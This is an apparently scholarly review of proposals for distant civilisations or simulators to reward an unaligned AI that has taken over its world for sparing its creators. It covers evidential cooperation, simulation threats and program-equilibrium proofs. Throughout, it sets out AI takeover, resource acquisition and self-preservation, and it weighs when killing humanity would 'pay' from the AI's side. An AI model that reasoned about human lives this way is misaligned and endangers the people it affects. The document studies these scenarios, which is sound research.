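In Matolcsi's trials, an AI that passes receives planets and does more or less what it likes with them, so the rewarders hardly need to know what it wants. Rewarders who analyse the AI's code without running it must instead produce what the AI values themselves, or build an agent that shares its goals and give the planets to that agent.

Planets seem a safe offer because of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AIs will tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers counteract this. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more space, time, matter and energy. Even a robot built only to play chess could use them to play better. Bostrom's *The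 Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds that this makes a superintelligence partly predictable to someone who knows almost nothing about its final goals. Bostrom also describes predicting what it wants from the goal its designers meant to give it, if they succeeded, or from the goals of a human whose brain they copied, if it inherited them.

Planets in another universe can't help an AI defend itself or build anything at home, so they are worth something to it only if it cares about what exists there. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, would accept those planets as a reward, but one that wants only its own galaxy filled with paperclips would not, unless it thinks it might be a simulated copy for which those planets are the only real ones.

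Some philosophers doubt that random goals lead to a desire for resources. J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He finds that the agent would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping its desires unchanged and having more choices later, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which include acquiring resources.

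This is less of a problem for the rewarders than for someone forecasting the behaviour of AIs in general. The rewarders deal only with AIs that have taken over a planet, and most of those presumably have some use for it. The bias against chance could matter more. A gamble averages good and bad outcomes, so it is seldom the best of several options for an agent with random desires. For an AI in a failed world, a reward from agents it will never meet is certainly a gamble. But if the rewarders know that the AI values planets in proportion to their number, they don't have to treat its desires as random, and the size of the offer determines whether it accepts.

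In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld (2017) suggests learning the values of distant agents by starting with human values, especially those of people who accept this kind of reasoning, and asking which values biological and cultural evolution would produce on other planets. Values that concern only an agent's own surroundings don't count, since nobody in another universe can serve them. These methods suit evolved beings better than AIs. For an AI, the counterpart of evolution would be training, and survivors who nearly built a dangerous AI themselves would have good evidence about how such AIs are trained. That evidence could mislead them, because projects that lose control may train their AIs differently from projects that don't.

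Rewarders who can't identify an AI's goal could divide the payment among the likely ones. Suppose an AI gives up one planet for a payment of ten, and it wants paperclips with probability 60%, obelisks with probability 30% and corkscrews with probability 10%. The rewarders make six planets of paperclips, three of obelisks and one of corkscrews. An AI that wants corkscrews then gets back only what it gave up, so it has no reason to accept. It would also like the corkscrews made as payment to other AIs, but it gets those whether or not it spares anyone. At equal measures, a ten-planet payment can therefore attract only AIs whose goals have a probability above 10%. With Greenblatt's figures, the payment is a hundred times what the AI gives up, and the threshold falls to 1%. Objects that serve several goals at once would help, such as one Matolcsi mentions that is both a paperclip and a corkscrew.

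Guessing an AI's goal slightly wrong can be as bad as guessing it completely wrong. If the AI values the rewarders' version of its goal a tenth as much as its actual goal, an offer of ten planets in exchange for one only breaks even. An AI that wants paperclips of a precise shape may place no value on paperclips of a slightly different shape. Giving the planets to an agent with exactly the AI's goals avoids this problem, but only if the rewarders can copy those goals from the AI's code or from a simulation.

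An AI that wants only to survive, protect its reward signal or finish a large but limited task may care little about getting more planets. Matolcsi would instead reward such an AI with a chance to survive or finish its task. He would guarantee this if the AI creates a successor that shares human values and hands over power to it, keeping only some space and protection for itself. An AI that keeps power but spares people would get a 50% chance, and one that harms people unnecessarily would get at most 25%.

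Suppose the AI thinks there is a one in ten chance that it is in such a simulation. Sparing people instead of harming them then raises its overall chance of survival by at least 2.5 percentage points, as long as it is no less safe in the real world. So it should spare them unless this lowers its chance of surviving in the real world by more than about 2.8 points. For handing over power, the limit is 8.3 points. The offer depends on the AI believing that it may be the simulated copy. If rewarders only predict the AI, they can't keep it running in its own world. They could run a copy elsewhere, but that rewards the AI only if it regards the copy as itself. Matolcsi also accepts that the larger bargain could fail because other simulators might make similar offers.

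### Goals that the rewarders would refuse to serve

Some AIs may want things that no decent civilisation would provide. Matolcsi considers this more likely than most other problems with his plan, because developers train AIs on human data, which may leave them with strong preferences about what happens to humans and other sentient beings. Some of these preferences would be harmless, and he would treat an AI that wanted to fill space with rats on heroin like one that wants paperclips. But if an AI had certain other preferences, giving it ten planets would be an atrocity.

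He would still promise to negotiate. An AI that spared its creators in the simulation could expect the rewarders to look for something that they found acceptable and that the AI liked as much as carrying out its original plan on ten planets. If it most wanted to hunt foxes, they might offer 30 planets stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing. This would be fair if the AI valued a robot hunt at least a third as much as a real one. He would give far more to an AI that planned to fill its whole universe with something horrible, if it bound itself not to do the worst of it.

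Goals about particular people are harder to satisfy. An AI might want to control the humans in its own world, but the rewarders wouldn't let it take away the freedom of simulated people. If the simulated people turned out to be actors, the AI might lose interest in them. Matolcsi accepts that no compromise may be possible with some AIs, and that these might destroy the Earth even if they suspected someone was watching. He expects such cases to be relatively rare.

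When the rewarders rule out a type of AI, Q_i is zero for that type, and rewarding other AIs gives it no reason to spare anyone. Matolcsi, for example, insists that every being in his simulations must end up glad to have existed, so he would never simulate an AI that was constantly miserable and could never be reconciled to its existence. Such an AI in a failed world could work out that nobody like him would have simulated it. It would conclude that its world was real and that it could kill everyone without losing a reward. Matolcsi would rather accept this than give up his principle, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely to arise.

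## Whether a forecast about a class gives one AI a reason to comply

Rewarders who can't predict any individual AI may still know how a class of AIs tends to behave, much as an insurer knows roughly how many drivers will crash but not which ones. They could base this forecast on a sample of simulations or on a general theory of how AIs develop. But each AI decides alone whether to spare its creators, so a reward that depends on how the whole class behaves may give it no reason to spare them.

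### Free-riding on the class

Suppose 1,000 AIs of the same kind take power in different worlds, and 600 of them spare their creators. The rewarders have promised ten planets to each AI that does so. They correctly forecast that 60% of the class will comply but can't tell which AIs these are, so they give every AI 60% of the reward, or six planets. An AI that spared its creators then has six planets, and an AI that took the Earth has seven, counting the Earth.

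Each of the 600 would have done better by taking the Earth. If they all see this, none of them spares anyone, the rewarders correctly forecast a share of zero, and every AI ends up with one planet. If all of them had spared their creators, each would have had ten. The forecast is perfect in every case, but discrimination is practically zero, because one AI's choice changes the share by only a thousandth. An exact forecast would therefore give that AI an extra hundredth of a planet in exchange for giving up a whole one.

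Philosophers call this a collective action problem. Many contributions together produce a good outcome, but a single contribution often makes no difference. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* (2024) gives the examples of voting and refusing to buy factory-farmed meat. Many philosophers conclude that people who judge acts by their consequences have no reason to contribute. Nearly all of these philosophers assume that a consequence counts only if it depends on the individual's act. Evidential reasoning does not rely on this assumption.

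Matolcsi's trials avoid free-riding in a different way, because the rewarders base each simulated AI's reward on its own actions. Free-riding is a danger when the rewarders rely on general knowledge without running copies, or when their copies differ so much from the real AI that it knows it isn't one of them.

### When one choice is evidence about many

Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* starts from a game that Douglas Hofstadter devised. Twenty people each receive a letter and reply C or D without consulting each other. Replying C adds $2 to everyone else's payoff, and replying D adds $5 to one's own. Each gets $38 if all reply C and $5 if all reply D, but D is better for each person whatever the others do. The letter also says that they were all chosen because they think alike about such puzzles.

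Someone who believes this can expect the others to reach the same conclusion, whatever it is, and should reply C. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to civilisations in distant parts of the universe, and other writers now call the idea evidential cooperation in large worlds.

The players don't have to be certain that they think alike. Suppose a player expects a larger share of the others to reply C if she does than if she replies D, and call the difference the lift. Replying C costs her $5, and she gains $38 if all 19 others reply C, so an evidential reasoner should reply C if the lift is more than 5/38, or about 13%.

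The lift can take the place of discrimination in the condition for sparing. Suppose the rewarders forecast correctly what share of a class spares its creators and pay every AI in the class that share of the full reward R. If L is the lift, and the other symbols mean what they did before, an evidential reasoner gains by sparing people when

m_B × R × L > m_A × c

If the offer is ten planets for one and the measures are equal, the lift must exceed 0.1 for the AI to gain by complying. Suppose an AI expects 70% of its class to spare their creators if it does so itself, and 40% if it doesn't, a lift of 0.3. It then expects seven planets if it spares people and five, including the Earth, if it doesn't. If the figures are 60% and 50%, it expects six planets either way. If they are 56% and 52%, it expects 5.6 planets from sparing people and 6.2 from taking the Earth, so the offer fails. If the rewarders'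 worlds have only a tenth of the measure, the AI merely breaks even with a lift of 1, the highest possible.

Oesterheld derives the same rule for two players. Each should help the other if the benefit is greater than the sacrifice divided by the lift. If each player is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, the lift is 0.8 minus 0.2, or 0.6, and the benefit must be more than five-thirds of the sacrifice.

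Oesterheld also argues that even a weak correlation is enough when there are many agents. Suppose only one agent in 10,000 is correlated with us at all, and our cooperation makes each of these 1% more likely to cooperate. If there are a billion correlated agents, we can expect 10 million more cooperators. The argument is weaker for a class payment, because the rewarders have to pay more AIs when the class is larger. A single AI's payment depends on the share of the class that spares people, and in this example that share rises by one in a million. That increase is far too small for an offer of ten planets, but it is more than enough if the AI gives up the equivalent of one star for a millionth of a universe, because the increase then has to exceed only 10⁻¹⁵.

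### How knowledge of the class weakens the evidence

An AI that knows nothing about how its class behaves can treat its own choice as a sample of one. Suppose it starts by considering every share of the class that might spare their creators, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. By Laplace's rule of succession, it should then expect two-thirds of the class to spare their creators if it spares its own, and one-third if it doesn't. The difference is 1/3, more than three times what the ten-planet offer requires.

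The lift falls as the AI learns what other members of the class did. If it knows what n of them did, the lift is 1/(n + 3). After seven cases it is 0.1, and the offer of ten planets only breaks even. With Greenblatt's figures, in which the reward is a hundred times what the AI gives up, the offer breaks even after 97 cases.

An AI can't observe what happens in other worlds, but it could learn as much from a good theory of its class as from thousands of cases. If it had the research that makes the rewarders confident in their forecast, it would lose its reason to comply. A class forecast therefore works best on an AI that knows much less about its own kind than the rewarders do. A young AI may well be that ignorant, but its successors may not be, which gives the rewarders another reason to insist that it bind itself early.

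Oesterheld illustrates the problem with a story in which a player in Hofstadter's game is about to mail in C. A postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly mentions that 18 of the 19 others will reply D. The player's own choice now gives hardly any evidence about what the others will do, so D is better. The other players have heard much the same and draw the same conclusion. Even if the worker had told everyone that all the others would reply C, each would still have gained by switching to D.

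Players who reason updatelessly avoid this. They reply C whatever the postal worker says, and the worker then has better news to pass on. An updateless AI would likewise judge its policy by what it believed before it studied its class, so later knowledge wouldn't reduce the lift.

### Which AIs decide alike

Gloor (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell* that two reasoners who follow the same procedure are unlikely to reach opposite conclusions if their situations are alike in the ways that affect the decision. Both should expect similar payoffs from their options, but it doesn't matter if one presses a red button and the other a blue one. One AI's decision could therefore be good evidence of another's even if their worlds had very different histories.

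For one AI's choice to be evidence about the others in its class, they also have to act for the same reasons. Oesterheld points out that doing something for a particular reason is no evidence about what agents who don't care about that reason will do. If an AI spares its creators because of an acausal reward, it learns nothing about AIs that reason causally, that have never thought of the rewarders or that refuse every offer. If those AIs choose independently of it, its compliance can't raise the expected compliance rate of the class by more than the share that reasons as it does.

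The lift therefore depends on how the rewarders draw the class. Suppose 5% of all AIs that seize power reason the way this one does. If the rewarders put every AI that seizes power in one class, the lift is at most 0.05, and an offer of ten planets fails. If they can pick out a narrower class in which half the AIs reason this way, the lift could be as high as 0.5. If they narrow the class until all its members decide alike, the lift is 1, and the class forecast is as good as a prediction of each AI. But to draw the class that narrowly, they must know how each AI reasons, which is most of what they would need to predict it individually.

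Some critics think that only near-copies are correlated strongly enough. A commenter on Richard Ngo's *A sketch of acausal trade in practice* cites Sylvester Kollin's argument that no real agent can do the calculations that functional decision theory requires. Real agents use approximations, and two agents are very unlikely to use the same ones unless they are exact copies. Copies have the same values, so they have nothing to trade. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, also finds it plausible that agents are much more correlated with those who share their values. He doubts that this kind of cooperation should guide people or early AIs, and his doubt probably extends to advanced superintelligences.

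Oesterheld is sceptical of this objection, since agents with all kinds of values could use the same decision theory. For an evidential reasoner, it is also enough that its choice changes the probabilities it gives to other AIs' choices, even if the match isn't exact. But Oesterheld acknowledges that no agreed method exists for working out these probabilities, so nobody can calculate the lift for a real class of AIs. The figures above show only how large the lift would have to be.

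An AI might also regard itself as an exception. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a player called Dennis adopts the policy "Cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". This gains him nothing, because he should then expect the other players to make exceptions for themselves too. Similarly, an AI that spares its creators "unless I want paperclips" should expect another AI to spare its own creators "unless I want obelisks".

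An AI has a better excuse for not complying if it differs from the others in a way that affects its payoffs. An AI with hostile aliens nearby loses more by delaying its expansion, so its choice is weak evidence of what AIs with empty surroundings will do. Knowing about such differences can change even what typical agents decide. Oesterheld imagines a long line of players who can each give $5 to the next player or keep $2. If they don't know their places in the line, each can reason that the player before will probably choose the same way, so giving is worthwhile. If they do know, the first player keeps the $2 because there is nobody before them to give them anything. The second player foresees this and does the same, and so on down the line, whereas updateless players would all give even if they knew their places.

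If a causal reasoner knows its world is real, even a large lift gives it no reason to comply, because its choice doesn't cause the others' choices. Oesterheld notes a partial exception. A causal reasoner that learns it will be copied tonight has a reason to commit today to cooperating with the copies, because the commitment will cause them to cooperate. This doesn't help the rewarders, because their branches separated from the AI's before the AI existed, and the other AIs in its class aren't copies made from it.

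Greater expertise may not make causal reasoners rare. Oesterheld cites a 2014 survey of philosophers in which about 30% endorsed taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as causal reasoning recommends, and about 20% endorsed taking only one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to endorse taking both. If AIs are similarly divided, a forecast about the class can influence only some of them. To influence the causal reasoners, the rewarders would have to make them doubt that their world is real.

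### AIs that want the same thing

In the examples so far, each AI cares only about the planets it receives itself. If all 1,000 AIs instead want as many paperclips as possible, wherever they are, none has a reason to free-ride. When one more AI spares its creators, the share of AIs that do so rises by a thousandth, and rewarders who forecast this exactly add a hundredth of a planet to each of the 1,000 rewards. The total increase is ten planets of paperclips, the same as if the rewarders had predicted and rewarded that AI individually.

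This calculation requires a forecast precise enough to reflect one AI's choice. If the rewarders rely on a theory that puts the share at about 60%, one unusual AI won't change their estimate, and sparing people is worthwhile only if others do the same for the same reasons. Each additional AI that does so brings in ten planets of paperclips and gives up one, for a net gain of nine. An AI therefore gains by sparing its creators if the expected number of other AIs that do the same is higher by more than one-ninth of an AI when it spares them than when it doesn't. In a class of 1,000, the lift need only exceed about 0.0001, compared with 0.1 when each AI cares only about its own payment.

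If DiGiovanni is right that correlation is strongest between agents with the same values, the case for cooperation between civilisations that want different things is weaker. But it helps rewarders who group AIs by their goals, because they only need paperclip makers to be correlated with one another, not with obelisk builders.

Some AIs have goals that only sound the same. Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host* gives the example of superintelligences that each want high reward for themselves. Another AI with the same wish doesn't help the existing ones get reward. Each cares only about its own reward, so these AIs have as much reason to free-ride as AIs with different goals.

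### What Treutlein's model proves

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* describes this kind of cooperation as a game. Its many players live in separate universes, and each has a type, meaning its values and circumstances. A player's expected utility is the value it produces for itself plus the value it expects the others to produce for it, weighted by how likely they are to be of each type. The model assumes that contributions from different universes add up. When there are very many players, each player's utility depends far more on what the others do than on what it does for itself.

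Treutlein proves that if the players choose independently, the only stable outcome is for each to pursue its own values. For correlated players, he uses the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium, a set of beliefs about what everyone will do under which each player's choice has the highest expected utility given that the player makes it. He proves that any outcome at least as good for every type as the uncooperative one can be a dependency equilibrium. An outcome in which the AIs spare their creators and the rewarders deliver the reward could therefore be stable.

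The theorem doesn't establish that AIs would reach this outcome, because the uncooperative outcome is also a dependency equilibrium. The proof also relies on beliefs that make the correlation as strong as possible. In the limit, a player who cooperates expects all the others to cooperate, and a player who departs from the agreement expects them all to act uncooperatively. This amounts to assuming a lift of 1. Treutlein leaves aside how to tell whether two agents' decisions are really related.

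Correlated players must also settle on the same bargain. An AI might expect ten planets for sparing its creators while the rewarders plan to give two. Treutlein suggests that players might converge on the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' gains compared with no agreement. If this is the natural choice for similar reasoners, an AI can work out the terms without predicting any particular rewarder.

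Doubt about the other agents reduces the gains from cooperation. In one of Treutlein's examples, two types can produce value for each other with diminishing returns. A player gains about 41% from cooperating if it thinks the others are equally likely to be of either type, but only about 5% if it gives the other type a probability of a quarter. This drop is an example of Armstrong's double decrease. If value instead rises with the logarithm of resources, and resources are a billion times the basic unit, the gain falls only from about 93% to 30%. Uncertainty therefore harms cooperation less between agents who soon have most of what they want than between AIs with linear goals.

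As in Armstrong's model, doubt that the others will cooperate has the same effect as doubt that they exist. An AI could therefore be confident about its own kind and still expect little from the rewarders.

Some researchers have also asked whether people's choices could be evidence about AIs' choices. The EA Forum's article *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* points to Lukas Finnveden's *ECL with AI* (2023), and the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists "Are our choices analogous to AIs' choices?" (2023). If the choices are analogous, people who decide to reward AIs have some evidence that AIs will spare their creators, even if those people can't predict what any particular AI will do.

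The two decisions are alike in that each side gives up a small part of its own world to serve a distant agent's goals. But the stakes differ, since people would give up ten planets to save one, while the AI would give up one to gain ten. The motives may differ too, since Matolcsi wants to give up planets because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed. By Oesterheld's rule about reasons, a decision made out of affection is no evidence about an AI that feels none.

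### Deals between clusters of civilisations

Some proposals for acausal trade need only coarse knowledge. In *A sketch of acausal trade in practice*, Ngo imagines a future humanity that controls many galaxies and studies how civilisations develop. He calls this science psychohistory, after the fictional science in Isaac Asimov's Foundation stories. Researchers would begin with human history, test their theories in simulations and gradually extend them to less familiar kinds of life. Ngo hopes that a few principles would explain a lot, as they do in the study of evolution.

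There are too many possible civilisations to consider one by one, so Ngo would sort them into clusters, mainly by what they value and whether they are willing and able to cooperate with distant agents. He would then look for deals that the clusters would make if they could meet. For example, highly individualistic civilisations might become somewhat more collectivist in exchange for collectivist ones becoming more individualistic. If civilisations disagree about how to divide the gains, each could follow the main methods of division in proportion to how many others favour them.

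AIs that seize power may be easier to classify than civilisations. Ngo observes that in the classic scenario, a single training process determines the AI's values, which then spread unchanged across everything it reaches. A forecaster would have to understand that process but could ignore most of the later history.

The values that Ngo expects civilisations to trade in include happiness, knowledge, fairness, beauty, individual rights and the preservation of a civilisation's heritage, but not sparing one's creators. An AI that agreed to give some weight to individual rights would have a reason to leave people alive and free, but one that agreed only to preserve their heritage might keep an archive and take the planet. Surviving humans and paperclip makers could make a separate deal about creators, but both clusters would have to think of it and arrive at similar terms. Ngo says his method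 requires civilisations to have roughly the same map of the clusters, and he expects many to make themselves easy to predict for this reason.

Nothing enforces these deals. If a paperclip maker takes the Earth, its cluster still gets the reward. But Ngo sorts civilisations by their values, so the members of a cluster largely want the same things. If they care about those things wherever they exist, they have much less reason to free-ride than a mixed group would, though they still have to believe that their choices are correlated.

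### Norms that many civilisations might share

General norms may be easier to predict than individual trades. To bargain with one distant partner, a civilisation needs a detailed model of that partner, including the partner's model of the civilisation. It could instead ask which rules almost any civilisation would want others to follow. One candidate is respect for boundaries, which means not crossing them without the consent of whoever is on the other side. People already apply this to their bodies, homes and countries, and civilisations might apply it to inhabited planets. An AI that kills its creators and takes their world breaks this norm about as badly as possible, so the norm does give it a reason to spare them.

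An AI still might not discover the norm or obey it. Most people accept such norms and still often treat each other badly. Civilisations could enforce the norm by refusing to trade with anyone who breaks it, but they would have to know which AIs break it. The AI has less to predict because it needs to foresee only a general rule, but the rewarders must still predict what individual AIs do.

The same applies to Bostrom's *AI creation and the cosmic host*. The host consists of the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale, such as advanced civilisations, superintelligences or gods. Bostrom suggests that it may support norms even in regions it can't reach, by making what happens in its own regions depend on its models of how others behave elsewhere. This is a conditional reward, so it too depends on discriminating between compliance and non-compliance. If there are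 many rewarders, each can offer less, since a thousand civilisations that each offer a hundredth of a planet together offer ten planets. But they still need to discriminate just as well.

Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than people at working out what the norms are. It should follow them if that serves its interests, but moral reasons would move it only if it had moral motives. He adds that some of the self-interested reasons may depend on uncertainty that later disappears. An AI that learns its exact position might lose its reason to comply.

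The host might want AIs to spare their creators, since it could care about people in regions it doesn't control, but Bostrom doesn't say that it would. He also considers the possibility that nearly all AIs that escape their creators' control end up with the same goal. If the host consisted mostly of such AIs, it might prefer a new AI to turn out the same way. If its members had killed their own creators, they would have little reason to reward other AIs for sparing theirs.

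Bostrom also doesn't say how much the creators' own wishes would count. He lists several possible rules, including one vote per person, one per civilisation and one per unit of energy. Eight billion people on a conquered planet might have considerable influence under the first rule but would have almost none under the last.

Oesterheld offers a more direct reason for the strong to spare the weak. He imagines a civilisation whose advisers recommend destroying a much more primitive one it has met, to take its resources. The civilisation doesn't know whether stronger ones exist. If others reason as it does, its own mercy is evidence that stronger civilisations would be merciful to it, even though the primitive one can never repay it. An AI that has defeated its creators is in a similar position, so it would have a reason to spare them even if nobody gave it planets in return or predicted what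 it would do. But this reason applies only to an AI that thinks something stronger might have power over it. An AI that knew it was the strongest could ignore this reason, unless it reasoned updatelessly.

Even an AI that accepts this argument may not apply it to its creators. Oesterheld says that a cooperator can exclude anyone who doesn't cooperate on the basis of the same kind of reasoning, because doing so doesn't make other cooperators more likely to exclude it. The argument would then give the AI no reason to show mercy to creators who had never accepted such reasoning.

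Agents who can contribute little also risk being left out when others choose their partners. In one of Treutlein's examples, the Nash bargaining solution gives two players 4.33 units each and a third player 5.67, although the third can do little for the others. The first two would do better to leave the third out and cooperate only with each other, which gets them 5 each. People under an AI's control likewise have little to offer distant civilisations. A norm that protects these people would probably need the support of civilisations that care about them for their own sake, and the most likely supporters are human civilisations in the branches where humanity survived.

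## Whether the AI can predict the agents who would reward it

A reward can influence an AI only if the AI expects it, so the AI must be able to predict the rewarders, who must also be able to predict the AI.

A second inequality expresses this. Suppose the rewarders' policy is to pay ten planets to every AI that spares its creators, and they predict perfectly which AIs do. Let a be the chance that an AI spares its creators if the rewarders have adopted their policy, and b the chance if they haven't. The rewarders value a rescued Earth as much as V planets of their own, and their worlds have the same measure as the AI's. The policy is worthwhile for them if

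V × (a − b) > 10 × a

If no AI spares anyone without a reward, b is zero and V only has to exceed 10. If half the AIs would spare people anyway and the policy raises that share to 60%, V has to exceed 60. If the AIs can't tell whether anyone has adopted the policy, a equals b, and the policy fails no matter how much the rewarders care about the Earth.

### Early costs and late knowledge

In the discussion under *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt points out that the AI gives up most by sparing people during its takeover and immediately afterwards, when it may still be bad at predicting distant agents. Both the rewarders and the AI would know that its early actions don't depend on what the rewarders do, so they would not trade. By the time the AI can predict them well enough to trade, it has already either made most of the sacrifice or killed everyone.

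A public statement of the reward rule would help, because a young AI could read the rule instead of deriving it. Matolcsi published a fairly detailed one. He would reduce his ten planets in proportion to the number of people the AI kills while taking over, but would still give two if it permanently left some human population alive in freedom. He would add ten for improvements to the Earth that its inhabitants don't really object to. However, the people who would reward an AI in our world live in other branches. Branches that separated from ours after he wrote this contain the same statement, but those that separated earlier, which probably have more measure, contain at best a similar one by somebody else. Greenblatt similarly says that a binding commitment might work if people specified it well, but that to save anyone here, aliens or people in other branches would have to make one too.

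The AI's ignorance can also count in favour of sparing people. One commenter argued that an AI can't know from the start that its creators had no chance of building a safe AI, and that Matolcsi's rules require it to commit itself before it has gathered much evidence of their competence. The commenter added that if the creators' chances had been good, the AI should find its own victory surprising, and being in a simulation would explain it even if nobody had promised to run one. This gives the AI a reason to doubt that its world is real, but doesn't show that the simulators would reward mercy.

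An AI can leave people alive until it knows more, then decide whether to keep sparing them. Suppose that sparing them permanently would use resources worth c to the AI and the reward is worth 100c, but the AI sees only a 0.5% chance that anyone will give it. The expected reward is 0.5c, so the AI wouldn't agree to spare them for good. If it can use 0.2c to wait and then find out for certain, it should wait, because it will use the other 0.8c only if the reward is real. Being able to decide later is worth about 0.5c, more than twice what waiting uses. But if waiting would use 0.8c because most of the resources are needed early, as Greenblatt would expect, the AI shouldn't wait.

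### Promises that nobody can enforce

Some of Matolcsi's readers doubted that people today can promise anything on behalf of a civilisation that will exist after superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, advised people to commit only to thinking the argument through once superintelligence exists, since acausal trade might turn out to be dangerous. Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, thought people couldn't commit to more than that, because nothing they do today would bind their later selves. If so, an AI would have to guess what those later selves will want.

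Matolcsi had wanted a commitment because he expected his motives to change. He fears for his friends now, so giving up ten planets seems a small sacrifice. A million years after everyone he loves has survived, it may look like a waste, and he wanted a way to urge his future self to do it anyway. Dai compared this to a child vowing to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures, a vow the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that the adult would usually honour the vow if it covered only one part in 100 million of the fortune.

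Dai wasn't convinced, because he thought future people probably wouldn't feel they owed their former selves anything. He also argued that small fractions seem trivial to rich people today because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the last. People who want to fill the universe with good things, and value each additional planet as much as the first, would feel the loss of a hundred-millionth much more.

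The AI doesn't need everyone to keep the promise. Since 80 people's shares of the universe would cover one part in 100 million, 10,000 promises would be enough even if only 1% of people kept theirs. A reward a hundred times as large would take 800,000 promises if the same percentage kept them. Matolcsi made a deliberately vague promise himself. If humanity wins and he lives to see it, he will argue for the scheme and, if necessary, spend a significant part of his resources on it, unless he learns of a serious reason not to. He invited others to leave similar promises in the comments for an AI to find.

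Greenblatt thinks such promises matter only under narrow assumptions. Updateless reasoners don't need them, because they already act as they would have promised to act. His example is three planets of equal measure, each with an independent 50% chance of losing control to an AI. The inhabitants would each give a thousandth of their future resources to avoid dying. If every planet that keeps control gives resources to the AIs on the others in exchange for sparing their creators, people die only if all three planets lose control, so each planet's risk falls from a half to an eighth. Everyone would accept this deal before knowing which planets will keep control, and updateless people on those planets honour it afterwards without a contract.

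Soares objected that competent civilisations can work out that they are competent. People don't share health insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a grapefruit-sized tumour, even if he argues that they would have agreed before anyone checked his health. Soares does expect some civilisations to rescue worlds that went wrong in ways their own could have. They would do this without having promised to, because they prefer a reality in which everyone lives. An AI can hardly settle this dispute by reading what people promised. It has to predict how their successors will reason about luck, which is harder than predicting whether they will give a stated reward.

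### When each side simulates the other

If the AI simulates the rewarders to find out whether they would reward it, the simulated rewarders simulate the AI to find out whether it will spare its creators. That simulated AI, in turn, simulates the rewarders, and so on, so neither side ever reaches an answer.

The rewarders can avoid this loop by using a rule that doesn't depend on what the AI predicts about them, such as "reward every AI that spares its creators, and no other". The AI then has to know only the rule, and the rewarders have to know only what an AI that knows the rule will do. In *49*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Oesterheld explained to Filan (2026) that a program that copies its opponent's choice works well if one player submits it first and the other responds. The loop returns if the rewarders first want to know whether the AI expects them to reward it.

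Game theorists study the loop in program games, where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's source code before it chooses. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld 2022) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. In the oldest solution, from the 1980s, a program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to another program. But a single extra space in one of the texts makes both defect, and agents who have never met are unlikely to write the same program.

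*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) replaces the comparison of texts with a search for proofs. Its program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If the AI and the distant agents follow the same rule, the AI spares its creators if it can prove that the agents will reward it, and the agents reward it if they can prove that it will spare its creators. The two sides cooperate, even though each seems to have to wait for the other to decide first.

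1. Let S be the statement "the AI spares its creators and the rewarders pay". If S has a proof, each side can find it, and each then does its part, so S is true.
2. Both sides can prove everything in step 1, because it follows from the text of the two programs.
3. A result in logic, Löb's theorem, states that whenever a formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S itself.
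4. S therefore has a proof. Both sides find it, the AI spares its creators, and the rewarders pay.

The AI and the rewarders can write their programs in different languages and even use somewhat different systems of logic. However, the search for a proof could go on forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of the theorem for programs that stop after checking every proof up to a certain length. The programs still cooperate if both limits are large enough, even if the limits differ. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two such programs would do, and all of them at first gave the wrong answer.

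The result depends on which proof the programs look for. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that "cooperate" and "defect" are only labels in the logic. If each program defected whenever it could prove that the other would defect, and otherwise cooperated, both would defect, by the same theorem. Filan compared this to a self-fulfilling prophecy. An AI and its rewarders may likewise find reasons to refuse if both start by looking for them.

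### A program that sometimes cooperates without looking

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids proofs altogether. Adapted to sparing, the AI's program has three lines.

1. Read the rewarders' program.
2. With a probability of 1%, spare the creators without looking any further.
3. Otherwise, run the rewarders' program on the text of this one. If its output is "pay", spare the creators. If not, take the planet.

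The rewarders' program has the same structure, with the roles reversed. It rewards the AI unconditionally 1% of the time. Otherwise, it runs the AI's program and rewards the AI only if the AI spares its creators.

Suppose the AI reaches line 3 and runs the rewarders' program. That program also reaches its third line and runs a copy of the AI, which runs a second copy of the rewarders. Suppose the 1% chance comes up for this second copy, so it outputs "pay". The copy of the AI then spares its creators, so the first copy of the rewarders pays, and the real AI spares its creators. Every chain leads to cooperation, because the last program cooperates outright and each of the others copies the choice of the program it ran. The chain contains 99 simulations on average, and fewer than 1% of chains reach 500.

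Neither side gains by cheating. Against these rewarders, an AI that always takes the Earth keeps it and has a 1% chance of getting ten more planets, for an average of 1.1, while an AI that runs the program gets ten. Rewarders who value a rescued Earth at 30 planets gain 20 by running their program, but only 0.3 on average if they never reward the AI. A larger chance of cooperating outright shortens the chain but makes cheating more attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma above, someone who always defects against a program that cooperates outright with probability ε gets 1 + 3ε on average, so cooperation is stable only if ε is at most two-thirds.

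Oesterheld proves that this program and the proof-based ones cooperate with each other, so two agents who can't discuss which method to use don't have to choose the same one.

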